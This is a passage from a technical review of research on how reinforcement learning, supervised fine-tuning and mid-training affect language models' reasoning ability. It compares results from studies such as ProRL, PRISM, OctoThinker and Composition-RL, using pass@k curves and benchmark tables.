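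How researchers prompt the base model can affect the comparison more than guessing does. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) tested a model that can answer with or without a long "thinking" phase, giving it 192 attempts at each of 50 hard problems. A problem counted as solved only if a judge model accepted the reasoning in all three votes. Before RL, the model solved five problems without thinking and 25 with it. After RL, it solved 26 without thinking and 30 with it, though another RL run reached only 23. A researcher who tested the model only without thinking would credit RL with about 20 problems that the model could already solve with thinking.

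### How solid is the crossover?

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance. The values at neighbouring k come from the same samples, so a run of negative differences between the curves may reflect chance results on a few problems. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compares the two models problem by problem and accepts a crossover only if there is good statistical evidence both that one model leads at small k and that it trails at larger k.

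Yang re-tested four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four seemed to fall behind their base models, at values of k from 25 to 74, but only the seven-billion-parameter model met the standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yang used a different set of problems and a limit of about 8,000 tokens per answer, half of Yue and colleagues' limit, so this was not an exact replication. The models that missed the standard may still have had a crossover, since 1,000 problems are often too few to detect one.

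The token limit strongly affected the results. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and models tend to run out more often before RL. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B ran out on 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR, an RL-trained version of it. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at 8,000 tokens, crossed without good statistical support at 16,000, and crossed with good support at 32,000.

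Yang then tested four RL-trained models on 1,060 competition problems, with a 32,000-token limit and 128 attempts at each problem. The table shows their lead over their pre-RL versions, which had all been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| RL-trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Where it falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Between k = 11 and 61 |
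| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No supported crossover |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No supported crossover |

Crossovers are therefore real for some models, but they are small and by no means universal.

On average, RL improved performance on hard problems, despite the deficit at large k. The effect varied between problems. Before RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128. The RL-trained version, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The deficit came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model had settled on one wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to start from, the model failed most of these problems.

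In a controlled experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts (k = 200) and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained with SFT stayed ahead of the base model throughout. Bansal and colleagues had seen narrowing only when SFT came before RL, but here it happened without a separate SFT stage. Qwen's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect as SFT, but nobody outside Alibaba can check this.

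### Longer training on more varied tasks

ProRL is the main counterexample to Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that RL extends what a model can solve if it runs long enough and covers more than mathematics. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and used GRPO with DAPO's filtering of problems. They penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, and periodically replaced that copy so that the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point.

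Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested the result with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Some of the tests came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, and the outcome varied from puzzle to puzzle:

- On hard graph-colouring problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- On counting animals' legs, it rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the earlier model was ahead, at 40% to 30%.
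- On three other puzzles, including another form of graph colouring, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts.

Across all 3,404 questions, the second release of ProRL solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, but the starting model had failed far more questions there. As a share of the questions it had failed, the gains were 5.5% outside mathematics and 6.6% within it. The higher count outside mathematics is therefore weak evidence that RL adds most where pretraining gave less practice.

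Some of the problems that the model no longer solved after RL may have been solved by lucky guesses before it. RL roughly halved the entropy of ProRL's final answers, and a model that gives fewer different answers makes fewer lucky guesses. On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 28 problems and the first release of ProRL solved 25. A model that guessed at random in 5% of those attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of guessing the answer to a given problem at least once. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false passes can affect results with this many attempts.

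*BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps, and that more training of the same kind only raised its average mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0. Sampling 512 answers per problem instead of 16 brought further gains with a similar total number of answers. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success, so ProRL probably levelled off partly because RL found too few successful answers to reward.

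### What an average over many skills hides

A benchmark of ordinary problems tests some skills that the model has mastered and others that it has barely begun to learn, and pass@k averages over all of them. If RL enables the model to solve five new problems but leaves it unable to solve eight that it could solve before, the score falls despite the five gains. Wu and colleagues give an example from LiveBench, where AceReason-7B and its starting model each solved 12 questions, but only ten were the same.

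*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during ordinary RL. Luck probably accounts for part of this, because a model that rarely solves a problem may fail all 256 attempts and then succeed when tested again.

The result of a further experiment is harder to attribute to luck. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight samples raised pass@256 over the whole benchmark, while training on easier problems could lower it. This suggests that the falling curves in Yue and colleagues' experiments depend on which problems RL used. It also counts against *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), which argues that ordinary RL can't effectively extend a model's abilities because problems beyond them earn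 no reward. Apparently the model does earn a few rewards on such problems, or practice on other problems makes some of them solvable.

Yuan et al. tested each depth separately in their string experiments instead of averaging across depths. They showed that on easy tests, reinforcement learning can appear only to rerank answers the model could already produce. Nobody can sort MATH or AIME problems by depth this cleanly, because their difficulty comes from several skills at once.

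### Planning and execution

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, studied which part of problem solving RL improves. They divide problem solving into planning (choosing the steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (spotting mistakes), but they measured only the first two.

The researchers used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH problems. For each test problem in MATH-500, GPT-4.1-mini turned the reference solution into a list of essential steps without the calculations, then checked 64 answers from each model. An answer passed on planning if it contained every step on the list. An answer that passed on planning also passed on execution if its steps had no errors.

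Even the smallest model planned most problems correctly, but how well a model executed its plans depended heavily on its size. RL improved execution in all three models and had less effect on planning. After RL, the models made fewer elementary arithmetic mistakes and contradicted themselves less, but they made about as many mistakes as before with high-school mathematics. Execution could be fragile before RL; on one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of success depended on whether it wrote "unit" or "block".

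RL also made accuracy much less sensitive to temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. A comparison at one fixed temperature can therefore favour one of the models, so Qin and colleagues used the best temperature for each. RL still brought no clear gain in pass@64. Two problems in a sample of the training set became solvable after RL, but none in the test set did.

This looks like the reverse of what Yuan et al. found, since execution is close to what the recipe calls atomic skills and planning is close to combining them. But Qin et al.'s models already planned most MATH-500 problems correctly, which left little room for RL to improve planning, while Yuan et al.'s stage 1 model ignored the nesting in more than half of its failures. RL may improve whichever part is going wrong, provided the model sometimes gets everything right.

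The measure may also understate planning ability, since a valid solution fails if it takes a different route from the reference. In their abstract, Qin and colleagues attribute the models' failure on new problems to poor planning, but their averages suggest that execution is the main weakness. Planning scores for the unsolved problems alone would help settle this. In an invented navigation task, RL did make more problems solvable when the researchers removed misleading cues, reduced the number of possible actions, or provided four times as much RL data.

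### Changed rules and changed images

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL generalises better than SFT, which is a separate question from whether RL adds abilities. It used two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. For versions with images, the researchers also tested the model on cards of a different colour and on cities other than New York.

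Llama-3.2-Vision-11B received some SFT, then either more SFT or RL with PPO, with equal computation for each option. The table gives accuracy under the changed conditions, measured per step in the rows on direction words.

| Change | Input | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values | Text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values | Images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
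| Direction words | Text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words | Images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | Images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | Images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In every row, RL raised the score and SFT lowered it. For the changed card values, though, RL gained only three or four points, and much of the gap came from the drop under SFT. A model choosing at random among a few directions would score far better than 1.3%, so the SFT model was probably still answering "north" when the instructions required "left". It had stopped following the instructions, which is a predictable result of fine-tuning on a single set of answers and need not happen with more varied data.

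RL also benefited from a checker that flagged wrong answers and let the model try again. For the same computation, RL improved accuracy on the changed card values by about half a percentage point with one try and by six points with ten. Later work makes the contrast with SFT look less fundamental. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes RL's advantage in vision-language models to the data it effectively learns from, and narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data.

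Chu and colleagues also tried RL on the card game without any SFT, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker could extract nothing to reward. SFT mainly supplied a readable format here, so this is evidence that some models need SFT before RL, but not that they need to learn the recipe's atomic skills first. Other models don't need SFT, since the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' comparison, including Llama-3.1-8B, went into RL without it. Chu and colleagues also found that after too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the changed rules.

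In the image version of the card game, RL also made the model better at reading the cards, while more SFT made it worse. The reward included a penalty for misreading the cards, so RL trained this basic skill directly. The result therefore doesn't show that rewarding only the final equation would have improved card reading.

### Chaining ordinary problems

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) came closest to trying the recipe on ordinary mathematics. They joined existing problems so that the answer to one supplies a number needed in the next. In their example, the first problem is to find the sum, X, of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. These values are 5 and 2, so X is 7. The second is to simplify 2((5p + Y) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9), where Y = X − 6. So Y is 1 and the final answer is 16p − 31, which is the only answer the checker grades.

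Four Qwen3 base models were trained with GRPO, either on 12,000 ordinary MATH problems or on about 199,000 two-problem chains made from them, with the same number of updates. The table gives accuracy after RL on the ordinary problems, then after RL on the chains.

| Model | Three-problem chains | Four mathematics benchmarks | Two general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40% → 69% | 16.6% → 20.2% | 51.2% → 53.9% |
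| 8B | 46% → 74% | 19.1% → 23.9% | 55.4% → 56.7% |
| 14B | 70% → 80% | 25.7% → 31.8% | 61.1% → 61.8% |
| 30B-A3B | 58% → 78% | 15.5% → 29.8% | 56.7% → 59.6% |

Neither kind of training included three-problem chains, so the first column resembles Yuan et al.'s test on deeper nesting. For the smallest model, a rise in accuracy on each link from 74% to 89% would produce the observed gain. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the chains' unusual wording.

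The gains on standard benchmarks are smaller but more convincing, because those problems have no such wording. Xu and colleagues say the benefit grows with model size. That claim depends heavily on the 30-billion-parameter model, which did worse than the eight-billion-parameter one after ordinary RL, so it had more room to improve. On three-problem chains, the two smallest models gained the most.

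Several control experiments on the four-billion-parameter model show that the link between the problems matters. All used the same number of training problems, and the scores are averages over all six benchmarks.

| RL problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8% |
| Linked, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked, with the first answer needed | 30.3% |

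Training helped only when the model had to work out the first answer and use it. This is good evidence that linked problems are useful, but the reason might be their difficulty. During ordinary RL, the model soon got every sampled answer right on about 75% of the problems, and those problems provide no training signal for GRPO. Linked problems are harder, so they produce more groups with both right and wrong answers, and harder single problems might have done the same.

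The chains were an efficient way to reuse old problems. When a partly trained model was trained further on 7,200 problems that it always solved, ordinary RL raised its average score by 0.4 points, even with up to 32 answers per problem. RL on chains of the same problems raised it by 2.7 points with eight answers.

Training on single problems, then pairs, then threes worked best, reaching 36.4%, whereas training on threes from the start reached 29.8%. The gradual version also trained for longer, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the order. Chains that led from a physics problem into a mathematics problem reached 32.6%, compared with 29.5% for RL on mathematics followed by physics.

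These results are what the recipe predicts for models that learned the single skills in pretraining. However, the links between problems are simple. Each problem passes only one number to the next, and the model doesn't have to merge two techniques, unlike in Sun and colleagues' combined problems. We also don't yet know whether SFT on worked solutions to the same chains would work as well as reinforcement learning.

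## Preparing open models for reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues improved results by changing the problems used in RL. Other researchers keep the RL the same and change the text the model learns from beforehand.

Such preparation can raise a model's score before RL, and it can increase how much RL adds. If one model goes from 30% to 40% and another from 10% to 35%, the first finishes ahead but the second gains more. A higher starting score is useful if the lead lasts through RL, but only a larger gain shows that the effect of RL depends on what the model learned earlier. The clearest evidence therefore comes from models that start RL with about the same score and finish with different scores.

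### Reasoning habits

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical RL training on Countdown, the number game that Yuan et al. used to test transfer. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

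The researchers attribute the gap to four habits: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). They used another language model to count these in the answers. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not produce these habits.

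To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits. They briefly fine-tuned the models on these solutions and then ran the same RL. One set of solutions showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other habit. After this training, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. Of two control sets, one contained no reasoning and the other contained meaningless filler as long as the real solutions. Llama finished at 30% to 35% after training on those, so longer answers alone did not help.

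During RL, the Llama model taught all four habits came to use backtracking and verification more often and the other two less often. Every dataset that taught habits included backtracking, so the experiment cannot show whether any other habit would have been enough by itself.

In a further test, Llama did just as well after RL when all the example solutions ended in a wrong answer. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than the correctness of the solutions. That is fair if "correctness" means the final answer, but a failed attempt at Countdown can still contain correct arithmetic throughout and several abandoned dead ends. The wrong solutions may have demonstrated nearly all the same skills as the right ones, in the same format. Solutions full of faulty arithmetic would have been a stricter test of the conclusion.

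The researchers also tried to teach the habits through ordinary mathematics. They used a larger Qwen model to sort mathematical web pages by how often the habits appeared, then to rewrite the pages as questions with reasoning and answers. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the habits and one with almost none. Llama matched Qwen's improvement on Countdown after further pretraining on the first set, but improved little after further pretraining on the second. Because both sets had the same format, size and rewriter, this is good evidence that the habits themselves made the difference. It also suggests that the habits take little data to teach, since 8.3 million tokens is less than a ten-thousandth of Olmo 3's 100-billion-token mid-training.

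Llama improved to about 30% without the habits, so they are not strictly necessary. They also differ from the recipe's atomic skills, which in Countdown are arithmetic operations. The habits govern what the model does when a combination of those operations fails. Knowing the operations may not be enough preparation for RL on problems that require search, as Countdown does.

### Mathematical text and answer format

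The same two model families also diverged on ordinary mathematics. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on competition-style problems. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and more accurate. Llama usually began with a boxed final answer, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. This gave RL very little reasoning to reinforce, and Llama barely improved.

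The researchers then mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens, varying the data, and repeated the RL. Before RL, models trained on two collections of mathematical web pages, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro, performed similarly, with the MegaMath model slightly ahead. After RL, the MegaMath model had improved a great deal, but the FineMath model had improved only marginally and still put its answer first and then repeated itself. Similarly, models mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before RL, but the one trained on 100 billion did better afterwards.

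When worked solutions made up a tenth of the data, their effect depended on their length. Short solutions gave no improvement over web text alone until the researchers also made instruction-following conversations 1% of the data. Long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects earlier steps, helped considerably but made RL unstable, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in accuracy. Raising the limit on answer length in stages, from 2,048 to 4,096 and then 8,192 tokens, kept training stable for 400 steps.

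For the final OctoThinker models, Wang and colleagues mid-trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text. They then trained three versions on 20 billion more tokens each, using long solutions, short solutions or both. The table shows the three-billion-parameter models' average scores on four mathematics benchmarks before RL.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 10.6% | Lowest |
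| Long solutions | 23.5% | About level with Qwen2.5-3B |
| Short solutions | 25.5% | Slightly behind |
| Both | 27.3% | Slightly behind |

The long-solution version scored lowest of the three before RL but did best afterwards. Among the one-billion-parameter models, it also started lowest but finished slightly behind the others. Long solutions may be good preparation only for models large enough to follow them.

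It is hard to say which ingredient made the difference. Solutions written by stronger reasoning models made up 30% of the long version's last 20 billion tokens, or about six billion tokens, so the "base" model had already been through something close to a large SFT stage. Such solutions teach mathematics, reasoning habits and answer format at once. Wang and colleagues list separating format from content as future work.

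### The gains from mid-training and RL

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-training more widely, on seven models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Mid-training used about 27 billion tokens of web text, conversations and worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. The paper reports scores at each stage for three of the models, so the two gains can be separated. The table shows these gains in percentage points for the best final version of each model. The average weights the three subjects equally.

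| Model | Stage | Mathematics | Code | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mid-training | +34.2 | +5.7 | +0.8 | +13.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | RL | +3.4 | +7.4 | +15.0 | +8.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Mid-training | +39.8 | +8.5 | +6.6 | +18.3 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | RL | +3.3 | +9.8 | +23.7 | +12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Mid-training | +40.7 | +9.7 | −2.9 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | RL | +6.8 | +5.8 | +17.7 | +10.1 |

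On average, mid-training added 14 to 18 points and RL added another 8 to 12. Runwal and colleagues give slightly different figures for LLaMA because they take its score before RL from a version mid-trained on a different mixture. Mid-training mostly improved mathematics, while RL made its largest gains in science.

The science test, GPQA-Diamond, has difficult four-option questions, so guessing gives 25%. Comparing versions that had the same RL on mathematics and code can show whether science data in mid-training affected the gain.

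| Model | Science data in mid-training | Before RL | After RL | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | 19.5% | 23.1% | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | 21.0% | 34.0% | 13.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | No | 19.0% | 35.5% | 16.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Yes | 29.1% | 52.9% | 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | No | 16.0% | 29.1% | 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 24.1% | 40.9% | 16.8 |

The two LLaMA versions had almost the same score before RL, but RL improved the one whose preparation included science data by nearly four times as much. This is PRISM's best evidence that preparation can increase the gain from RL. For Mistral, most of the final difference existed before RL. Runwal and colleagues summarise the advantage of adding science data to mathematics and code as 17 to 28 points, but the final difference in their results is 11 to 17 points.

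The obvious explanation is that the models had already learned most of the science they used, since RL on mathematics and code problems is unlikely to have taught them much of it. However, the science data consisted of worked reasoning, so it may have taught them how to approach such questions as much as it taught them facts. Answer format probably also contributed. Several of the scores before RL are well below 25%, which suggests that many answers were unfinished or unreadable, and RL could have fixed that without making the models better at science.

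In mathematics, by contrast, the Mistral version with science data led the version without it before RL, 41.3% to 29.3%. After the same RL, they scored 48.3% and 48.6%, respectively. Comparing the models only before RL would therefore have suggested a large benefit from the science data that did not last.

### Was mid-training essential?

Runwal and colleagues also ran RL on four of the models without mid-training. Scores on AIME competition problems stayed near zero for three of them, and Granite finished about 37 points lower in mathematics than its mid-trained version. The researchers conclude that mid-training is essential for RL.

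The comparison favored the mid-trained models. To choose the mathematics problems, the researchers had the mid-trained Granite attempt each one 16 times and kept those it solved exactly once. A model without mid-training would very rarely solve such problems, so most of its attempts would have earned no reward. A fair test would use problems that each model can already sometimes solve. The researchers also did not give the unprepared models extra RL to match the computation spent on mid-training, as Zhang and colleagues did with their small models. The fourth model, Nemotron-H, made moderate progress on AIME without mid-training. Runwal and colleagues suggest that its pretraining included more mathematics.

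The researchers also compared the models' weights. RL moved the weights by about the same distance, and in the same parts of the network, whether or not mid-training had come first. The abstract calls these "identical weight changes", and the researchers infer that mid-training put the model in a state from which RL could succeed. But changes of similar size can differ in direction. Two different mid-training mixtures moved Granite's weights by almost equal distances, yet the directions of the two changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.52, where 1 would mean the same direction. The model may likewise have learned quite different things during RL depending on whether it had been mid-trained.

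The researchers argue that RL taught the models something new, citing code problems that Granite failed in all 16 attempts after mid-training and gradually learned to solve during RL. But 16 failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt, so Granite may already have been able to solve many of those problems occasionally before RL.

### Head starts that RL did not widen

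Some preparation gives a model a large lead without increasing the gain from RL. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained several eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. A fifth of the tokens were questions with worked answers for every model except the baseline. They then fine-tuned every model on a smaller set of long, high-quality solutions, and ran GRPO on the baseline and the best of the others. The table gives averages over the same eight benchmarks.

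| Reasoning data in pretraining | After SFT | After RL | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 37.9% | 1.8 |
| Large, varied set plus high-quality set | 56.9% | 56.7% | −0.3 |

On these benchmarks, RL narrowed the advantage from 20.8 points to 18.7, although Akter and colleagues say that it widens at every stage. The early data put the model far ahead before RL, which then added almost nothing to its score. The baseline's small gain is hard to interpret, because its score rose by 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, from 16%, but fell by 11 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

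The same study tested whether a model that had missed the early reasoning data could catch up through more SFT. With twice the SFT data, the baseline still finished 3.3 points behind the weakest of the other models. Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot replace reasoning data in pretraining. But the early data came to about 200 billion tokens, whereas doubling an SFT stage of 4.8 million examples adds roughly 50 billion if each has about 10,000 tokens. The result shows that a smaller amount of late data did not make up for a larger amount of early data. To show that timing matters, the researchers would have needed to give both models the same amount.

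A lead from mid-training also persisted in a study of software agents, which work on programming tasks over many steps by reading files, running commands and editing code. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) mid-trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 100 billion tokens, mostly software-engineering data. They then put the mid-trained model and a copy without mid-training through the same SFT, followed by 20 steps of GRPO. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

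| | After SFT | After 10 RL steps | After 20 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 61.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Mid-training | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

During RL, the mid-trained model kept its lead of about two points, but neither model improved. Singhal and colleagues say that 20 steps with one random seed can show only that this lead isn't lost when RL begins, not that mid-training increases the gains from RL.

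Their choice of problems was fairer than PRISM's because they used only problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Mid-training also made RL more efficient. The mid-trained model wrote answers that were 12% shorter and made formatting errors about a tenth as often, and each attempt took about 15% less time.

### When a higher score predicts a worse result

Developers often start RL from the SFT version with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO. In one series with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL.

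The two scores diverged most clearly when the researchers repeated the SFT data or chose easy examples:

- Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct kept improving for up to four passes through the SFT data, but its score after RL stopped improving after two.
- Qwen3-4B scored much higher after SFT than before it, yet more SFT led to a lower score after RL.
- Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but the score after RL was significantly lower.

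In these cases, SFT raised the starting score but reduced the gain from RL, sometimes by enough to make the final model worse. Aphale and Liu saw the same danger in their coding model. But some repetition helped in most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, where two passes through half the examples worked better than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

One likely reason for the harm is a loss of variety. A model that has nearly memorised its examples, or has learned only short and easy ones, gives RL fewer different solutions to choose from. The two best predictors of the final result fit this explanation. One is the model's loss on worked solutions kept out of training, which rises when the model starts to memorise. The other is pass@k at a large k, which is close to the full-solution support that Qu recommends measuring. Predicting the final result from these measures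 instead of the ordinary score raised R² (the share of variation explained) and rank correlation by up to 0.5. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any SFT model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another.

Both measures predict a model's score after RL, which is what a developer needs to know. But a model can score high after RL because it already scored high before, so the measures are weaker evidence of how much RL improves the score.

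These measures may also work only near the end of training. Singhal and colleagues tried several, including one based on loss, on models that had not yet been through SFT, and found none reliable enough to guide their choices. For example, 500 billion tokens of mid-training raised the success rate on a test of reconstructing a file from its edit history from 0% to 27%, but after SFT the model's advantage on SWE-bench Verified was less than four points. The researchers therefore judge each mid-training mixture by testing the model after a short, standard SFT stage, which takes more compute but tests the model closer to its final use.

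### Which of these could be prerequisites?

These studies suggest that a model may need four things before RL. One way to sort them is by whether RL could provide them itself.

| What the model needs | Clearest evidence | Could RL provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | LLaMA's larger gain in science after science data | Mostly not, since right-or-wrong rewards carry few facts |
| Reasoning habits | Llama on Countdown with and without backtracking examples | Not for Llama in 250 steps |
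| Readable answer format | Llama's habit of answering first and then repeating itself | Often, if some answers already earn a reward |
| Variety of solutions | Worse results after RL in models with too much SFT | Unlikely, since RL often reduces it |

Knowledge is the closest of the four to the recipe's atomic skills. A lack of answer format is the easiest to mistake for a deeper deficiency, because a model that cannot present an answer scores the same as one that doesn't know it. The other two concern how a model looks for a solution, which the recipe does not mention. Long worked solutions can supply the first three together, which is useful to developers but makes it hard to tell which one RL needed. Gandhi and colleagues' use of filler and wrong-answer examples remains the best attempt to tell them apart.

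### How developers order the stages

Mid-training has become a major stage of training. According to Singhal and colleagues, the 2026 technical report on GLM-5 describes mid-training on about 1.55 trillion tokens, using progressively longer documents. The Qwen3-Coder-Next report of the same year describes mid-training on trillions of tokens, including 600 billion from whole software repositories.

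Singhal and colleagues recommend this order:

1. Pretraining on short passages, of about 8,000 tokens for Nemotron.
2. Mid-training on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, long enough for a whole repository.
3. A short stage that extends the limit to a million tokens.
4. SFT, kept short so that RL still has room to improve the model.
5. RL.

Runwal and colleagues found that mid-training worked better after the long-document stage than before it. A three-billion-parameter Granite model scored 23.6% on AIME 2024 when mid-training came after that stage and 10.0% when it came before. They caution that the later checkpoint may have been a better model to begin with. Mid-training after the long-document stage also made the models worse at handling long documents, because it used passages of only 8,000 tokens. An eight-billion-parameter Granite model's score on a test of 128,000-token documents fell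 from 59% to 6%, and further training restored only part of the loss. Singhal and colleagues avoided this by mid-training on long passages and then extending the model's context limit. Their model scored 80% at 256,000 tokens, compared with 77% for a model that had skipped mid-training.

As in the two-stage recipe, the model learns from text first and is rewarded later, but here the text contains much more than basic skills. A tenth of Singhal and colleagues' mid-training data consists of recorded agent sessions, in which a model reads code, edits it, runs tests and recovers from mistakes. Mid-training without those sessions raised the SWE-bench Verified score, measured after full SFT, from 59.7% to 60.5%. Including them raised it to 63.5%, so most of the benefit came from examples in which the skills were already combined.
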